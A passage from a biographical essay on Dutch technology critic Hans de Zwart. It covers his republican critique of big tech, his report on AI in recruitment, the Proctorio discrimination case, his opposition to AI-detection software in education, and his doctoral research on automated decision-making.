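He therefore relies on micro-domination, an idea Tom O'Shea developed to describe the lives of disabled people who depend on others for many small things. No single interference is worth a complaint, but together they seriously limit a person's freedom. Hoeksema believes that a feed's repeated nudges towards certain political messages can add up in the same way. This works better for one person than for a whole population, because O'Shea's disabled person experiences all the interferences herself. Adding up slight nudges to millions of users shows that the company is powerful, but not that any one of them is seriously unfree. The combined effect matters more for elections and public debate, where De Zwart's argument is also strongest.

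Another answer is that De Zwart escaped from a company but not from the system it belongs to. Some republicans draw on nineteenth-century labour reformers, who saw that a worker could leave any one employer but still had to work for another. Similarly, a person can give up Google and still depend on a digital world that a few companies have built. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many European governments used Google's and Apple's infrastructure for their contact tracing apps, and no citizen could change that by deleting an account. *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, also defends non-domination and examines how far the worry about domination extends beyond online platforms.

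De Zwart's paper contains both ideas without separating them. He accuses particular companies of arbitrary control, but the missed basketball game fits the other explanation better. He stood in an empty gym because all the other players used WhatsApp, not because anyone at Facebook had decided that he should. Pettit thinks that only agents, meaning people or organised groups, can dominate, although social structures may help them do it. Other republicans say that the structure itself dominates, which covers more cases but makes it harder to identify who is responsible. Hoeksema accepts both kinds of domination and gives priority to the structural kind.

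If the trouble is one powerful company, more competition and an easy way to leave may be enough. If it is the structure, people also need alternatives that they own or govern together, and Hoeksema wants governments to invest in these. In Radboud University's *Online freedom faces renewed pressure*, he adds that citizens should deliberately choose alternatives even when these are less obvious, but that this can work only alongside structural reforms. By that standard, De Zwart's home-made replacement for Google was reasonable, though it did little for anyone else's freedom.

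### A right to contest decisions

Pettit argues that power is legitimate only if people can contest decisions effectively. Their consent is not enough, because a majority can agree to something that treats a minority arbitrarily. Decisions must rest on open debate instead of bargaining, so that people have a basis for contesting them. People also need a channel for their objections and a forum that hears them. Pettit wrote these requirements for states, but De Zwart applied them to technology companies because he thought their hold over people's lives was becoming very similar to government.

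He found almost nothing that met them. European data protection law required companies to get people's consent, but he saw no serious way to contest what the companies then decided. Facebook's share structure kept control with its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, which made it "an empire of a single man". Personalised feeds made things worse, because citizens who see different political messages find it hard to debate them in public. De Zwart acknowledges that liberals can also object to such feeds, since choosing what someone sees is a form of interference.

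Hoeksema is wary of treating companies as small states that need their own constitutions. Companies have commercial interests and no democratic culture, and they fall under the jurisdiction of existing states, so he wants democratic governments to control them by law. De Zwart does not say who should supply the missing controls.

The European Union has since supplied one of them. Hoeksema notes that its Digital Services Act gives users a way to seek redress against decisions by very large online platforms, which in Pettit's terms is a channel for objections. It would have been useful to Women on Waves in its 2018 dispute with YouTube. De Zwart's complaint that people cannot seriously contest such decisions is therefore partly out of date. But a user who wins back an account still has no say in how the company makes its money or who owns it. Hoeksema also objects that European law still treats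 the digital world as a market, in which people have rights as consumers but little control as citizens.

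## Lecturer and researcher in Amsterdam

De Zwart left Bits of Freedom at the end of 2019. The earliest firm evidence of him at AUAS dates from May 2022, when he and his colleague Pascal Wiggers published *Als de machine kiest* ("When the machine chooses"), a report on AI in recruitment. He had probably started by autumn 2021, because the report cites a website they consulted on 18 November 2021.

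Little is known about the time in between. In November 2020 he wrote an article for the magazine *Lilith* about deleting social media accounts, and in 2021 he co-wrote one for the newspaper *Het Parool* about exam software. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences lists both articles among his publications, but it also includes articles from his years at Bits of Freedom, so the list does not show when he joined the university.

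He may have worked first at NHL Stenden, a university of applied sciences in the north of the Netherlands. Zotero, a program for managing references, hosts a group called *Denkgereedschap voor Technologie* ("thinking tools for technology"), and its undated member page gives NHL Stenden as his affiliation. Zotero's users fill in their own profiles, so the affiliation is probably not made up. But his biographies don't mention NHL Stenden, and the entry could just as well refer to a guest lectureship as to a job.

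De Zwart is a lecturer and researcher at AUAS, in the Responsible IT group of the Faculty of Digital Media and Creative Industries. Wiggers has led the group since April 2024. Several of De Zwart's colleagues list the courses they teach on the university's *Team and contact* page, but he does not. Vasilis van Gemert, who teaches web design in the Communication and Multimedia Design programme, calls him "my colleague" in an April 2026 post on his blog, *Nerd*. The post describes De Zwart's method of keeping up with websites by sorting them into folders for the morning, the day and the week. De Zwart may therefore teach future designers, though the two could also know each other from elsewhere in the university.

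According to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he also sits on the university's ethics commission for research. Outside the university he is a co-founder and board member of the Racism and Technology Center, a director of the Center for the Advancement of Infrastructural Imagination and secretary of Circusbende.

### When the machine chooses

The city of Amsterdam commissioned the recruitment report to learn how employers were already using AI to find and select staff, and whether this was likely to help or harm diversity. De Zwart knew the employer's side of the subject because he had once advised Shell's human resources department on technology.

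He and Wiggers reviewed the literature and held 22 interviews with software developers, recruiters, users and academic experts. Of the 23 people they thank, 15 worked for companies that sell recruitment software. Only one, from Unilever, worked for a large employer outside the recruitment trade. They interviewed nobody as a job applicant. The report is therefore a better guide to the software on sale in 2022 than to how well that software worked. De Zwart and Wiggers say that their descriptions of the products are based on suppliers' claims, some of them questionable.

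More than 150 products were on the Dutch market. Some write job advertisements and show them to selected Google or Facebook users. Others match CVs to vacancies, infer applicants' personality from how they write, or test them with simple online games. Suppliers often have an employer's most successful staff play the same games, then look for applicants with similar results. None of the people interviewed used software that reads emotions from a face or voice, which the paper attributes to the controversy around it.

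The report acknowledges the possible benefits of screening CVs with software. A recruiter with a thousand CVs can't read them all carefully, and may be put off by a photograph or an unattractive typeface. Software can ignore both. It also applies fixed criteria, so an auditor can measure whether it disadvantages a group, which is much harder with a recruiter's intuition.

If most of those successful employees are men under 40, the software may learn to favour them. Removing age and gender from the data helps only partly, since a person's address or education can indirectly reveal ethnicity, gender or social status.

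An employer can also require equal outcomes, but that protects only the groups it has thought of. Suppose a program invites 50 men under 40 and 50 women over 40. It has chosen equal numbers of men and women, and of younger and older people, but no women under 40. The employer could add a separate requirement for that group, but each new requirement takes more data, and someone with a very unusual CV may still fit none of the patterns.

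It is also hard to find out whether the software chooses well, because an employer can follow the people it hires but never sees how the people it rejected would have done. De Zwart and Wiggers do not accept the usual reassurance that a human makes the final decision. That may be true of the person who gets the job, but many of the others have already received a rejection that no human looked at.

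Their advice takes the form of a discussion tool, published separately as *AI in Recruitment Discussietool* (2022), for organisations that want to use such software anyway. It has five main questions:

- What does your organisation consider fair recruitment?
- What about the data you need?
- Do people stay in charge of the process?
- Are your organisation and the technology free of prejudice?
- Are you sure that the technology works, and will go on working?

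The report also suggests that employers have an experienced recruiter repeat some of the software's searches by hand and compare the results. A ranking should come with reasons, and ideally a recruiter could ask what small change would reverse the order of two candidates. De Zwart and Wiggers particularly liked how one organisation gave applicants their test results and let them decide whether to share them. This gives applicants some control, though perhaps less than it seems, because an employer may assume the worst about anyone who keeps the results private.

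Two of the report's claims are open to correction. It says that Dutch law forbids positive discrimination, but the law lets employers give preference to women or ethnic minorities under strict conditions. The authors also think it unlikely that a selection tool would become so successful that everyone adopts it, which would shut the people it misjudges out of every job. But their own list of suppliers includes Textkernel, whose matching software many other suppliers build into their products, so an applicant could meet the same mistake at several companies, even ones that have never heard of Textkernel.

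They were quicker to see what applicants would do. In May 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they wrote that applicants might soon use AI to write the text from which an employer's software infers their personality. They foresaw an arms race between applicants' and employers' software. The forecast was good, and it was a bad sign for suppliers that sold their language tests as hard to manipulate.

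De Zwart discussed the subject in a 48-minute radio programme, BNR Nieuwsradio's *AI in recruitment* (2023). In July 2024 he, Wiggers and two colleagues presented their group's work to the city's digital programme (HvA Research Database, *Responsible IT*, 2024). The city was evidently still interested, but we can't tell from this whether any employer changed how it hires.

### The Proctorio case

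De Zwart's work on exam software began as activism. During the Covid-19 pandemic, universities used proctoring software to watch students through their webcams as they took exams at home. In the 2021 *Parool* article, he, Naomi Appelman and Jill Toh called on the University of Amsterdam not to hide the racism of proctoring behind "fine words".

The best-known Dutch complaint came from Robin Pocornie, a student at another university, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU). She said that Proctorio, the program the VU used, failed to detect her face because of her skin colour. Detecting that someone is in front of the camera is simpler than recognising who it is. When detection fails, a student can have trouble getting into the exam or staying in it.

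Pocornie took her complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that judges discrimination cases but can't enforce its rulings. The Racism and Technology Center advised her. Under Dutch equal-treatment law, a complainant only has to present facts that make discrimination plausible, and the other side then has to prove that it did not discriminate. In December 2022 the Institute found a presumption of discrimination, because Pocornie's experience matched research in which face detection worked less well on darker skin. It gave the VU the chance to refute this presumption.

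In October 2023 the Institute ruled that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie, because the VU's evidence about her exams did not show that it had worked worse for her than for others. But the Institute also ruled that the VU had discriminated in how it handled her complaint. A university has to investigate carefully when a student reports discrimination, and the VU had not done so when she first complained.

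The Racism and Technology Center answered that the case showed how hard it is to prove discrimination by an algorithm. This is a fair point about the evidence. A student knows what happened on her own screen, but to show that other students had less trouble, she needs the records of everyone's exams, which the university and its supplier hold. The law partly makes up for this by shifting the burden of proof, but the student must then find the flaws in an analysis of data she did not collect.

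The Center's point does not show that the Institute got the facts wrong. A poor connection or bad lighting can also interrupt an online exam, and research on average error rates can't show what went wrong on a particular day. The ruling concerned one person's exams, so it did not clear Proctorio for every student with dark skin.

De Zwart published two articles on the Center's website while the case was still open. In June 2023 he wrote about ways to represent skin tone, contrasting "Google's hubris" with "the simplicity of Crayola", the crayon maker. Researchers need a skin-tone scale to test whether a camera or program works equally well for everyone. In July he reviewed research on face detection and concluded that it "still has problems with darker faces". That general conclusion is compatible with the later ruling on Pocornie. De Zwart sat on the board of the organisation advising her,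 so he was not a neutral observer. According to The Next Speaker, the national newspaper *De Volkskrant* also interviewed him about the case.

### Students who use ChatGPT

A year later he made a similar argument about another kind of exam control. In *Leuk of niet, door de opkomst van AI zul je als docent* (2024), the manuscript of an opinion article for *de Volkskrant*, he wrote that his students were increasingly and "shamelessly" having ChatGPT do nearly all their writing. He wanted schools and universities to stop using software against it.

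Plagiarism software compares a student's text with online sources and other students' work, and shows how much of it matches. A teacher can look up the matching passage and settle the question. ChatGPT produces new text, so there is no original to look up. Suppliers therefore added AI detection, which only estimates the chance that a machine wrote a text. Neither the teacher nor a wrongly accused student can prove who wrote it.

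De Zwart supported this with OpenAI's own detection tool, which labelled nearly 10% of human texts as written by AI. That error rate would be unacceptable even if the tool caught every AI text. In a class of 100 where 10 students use AI, it would flag all 10, but also about 9 of the 90 who did their own work, so nearly half the accusations would be false. He added that Stanford researchers had found that such tools more often flag people who write in a second language. He also objected that checking everyone starts from distrust, which harms the relationship between teacher and student and therefore learning.

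The figures are weaker evidence than he suggested. OpenAI had withdrawn its tool in July 2023 because it was not accurate enough, so its error rate is little evidence about the products that universities were paying for a year later. The Stanford researchers tested essays in English, while he was writing about Dutch education. And software that can't recognise ChatGPT's work can still find a paragraph that a student copied from a website. His better argument is that a teacher should not punish a student on evidence that neither of them can check, whatever the software's error rate.

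He was confident that he could recognise AI himself, by its "mediocre" tone and by paragraphs in faultless Dutch that say almost nothing. A teacher's judgement can be wrong too, and anyone who finds faultless Dutch suspicious may end up doubting the students who had to work hardest for it. He avoids contradicting himself because, when he notices that many students have let a machine do their thinking, he changes his assignments and the way he tests instead of accusing anyone. If he is mistaken, he has only done some unnecessary work. AI models have also become much better writers since 2024, which makes tone a less useful clue and his remedy more necessary.

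He said that teachers have to be "creative" in what they ask and how they check what students have learned, but not what the new assignments should look like. He admitted that this takes a lot of work. An oral exam, for example, is hard to fake with ChatGPT, but a teacher with a hundred students has to hold a hundred exams. He suggested paying for the work with the money that now goes to American suppliers of plagiarism software, but he estimated neither amount, so it is unclear whether the money would be enough.

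De Zwart had headed his manuscript with the claim that AI meant the end of plagiarism software "and that's fine". The newspaper shifted the emphasis to teachers having to adapt whether they like it or not, and printed the piece as *Leuk of niet, vanwege AI zul je als docent je onderwijs moeten*. De Zwart wrote that he had mixed feelings about students using AI but leaned towards not wanting it. He argued for adapting because he thought students would use it anyway.

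This is the most recent item on his AUAS publication list. By August 2026 he was sending out a free newsletter of selected articles on AI, and The Next Speaker was offering him for talks on AI in recruitment and on the role of moral imagination in protecting public values. One of the recorded talks it promotes is *The Future is False Positive*.

### The doctoral project

De Zwart is also working on a doctorate in political philosophy at Radboud University in Nijmegen. In June 2026, PhilPeople listed his thesis, *A Neorepublican Perspective on Automated Decision-making*, as in progress. His AUAS publication list contains no part of the thesis.

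The Next Speaker describes the subject as profiling through machine learning. Profiling software compares information about a person with patterns in data about many others to estimate how likely that person is to commit fraud or succeed in a job, for example. The title suggests that De Zwart will judge decisions based on these estimates by the standard of freedom as non-domination, the idea he used against Google and Facebook in 2018.

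PhilPeople lists his specialisms as republicanism and algorithmic fairness. Researchers on algorithmic fairness often compare groups, for example by asking whether a program wrongly rejects women more often than men. Neorepublicans also ask who controls the program and whether the people it judges can do anything about it. Even if proctoring software detected faces equally well across groups, a student who could neither refuse it nor contest a suspicion of cheating would still depend on her university's goodwill.

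The question is harder for governments than for Google, because neorepublicans accept fraud checks by a state that its citizens control. The thesis will therefore presumably need a standard for how much control is enough. A right of appeal is of little use to people who don't know that a profile selected them, but publishing every criterion would help fraudsters avoid selection.

This is also a current political issue in the Netherlands. In 2026 a state commission called for a halt to the government's current risk profiling, the use of profiles to decide whom to check. In an earlier case, DUO, the agency that pays student grants, selected students for fraud checks by their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. Ethnicity was not among the criteria, but students with a migration background were checked much more often, and in 2024 the government apologised.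 The students could not object to the criteria because DUO had not disclosed them. De Zwart and Wiggers had warned employers about two of the same details, education and address, in 2022.
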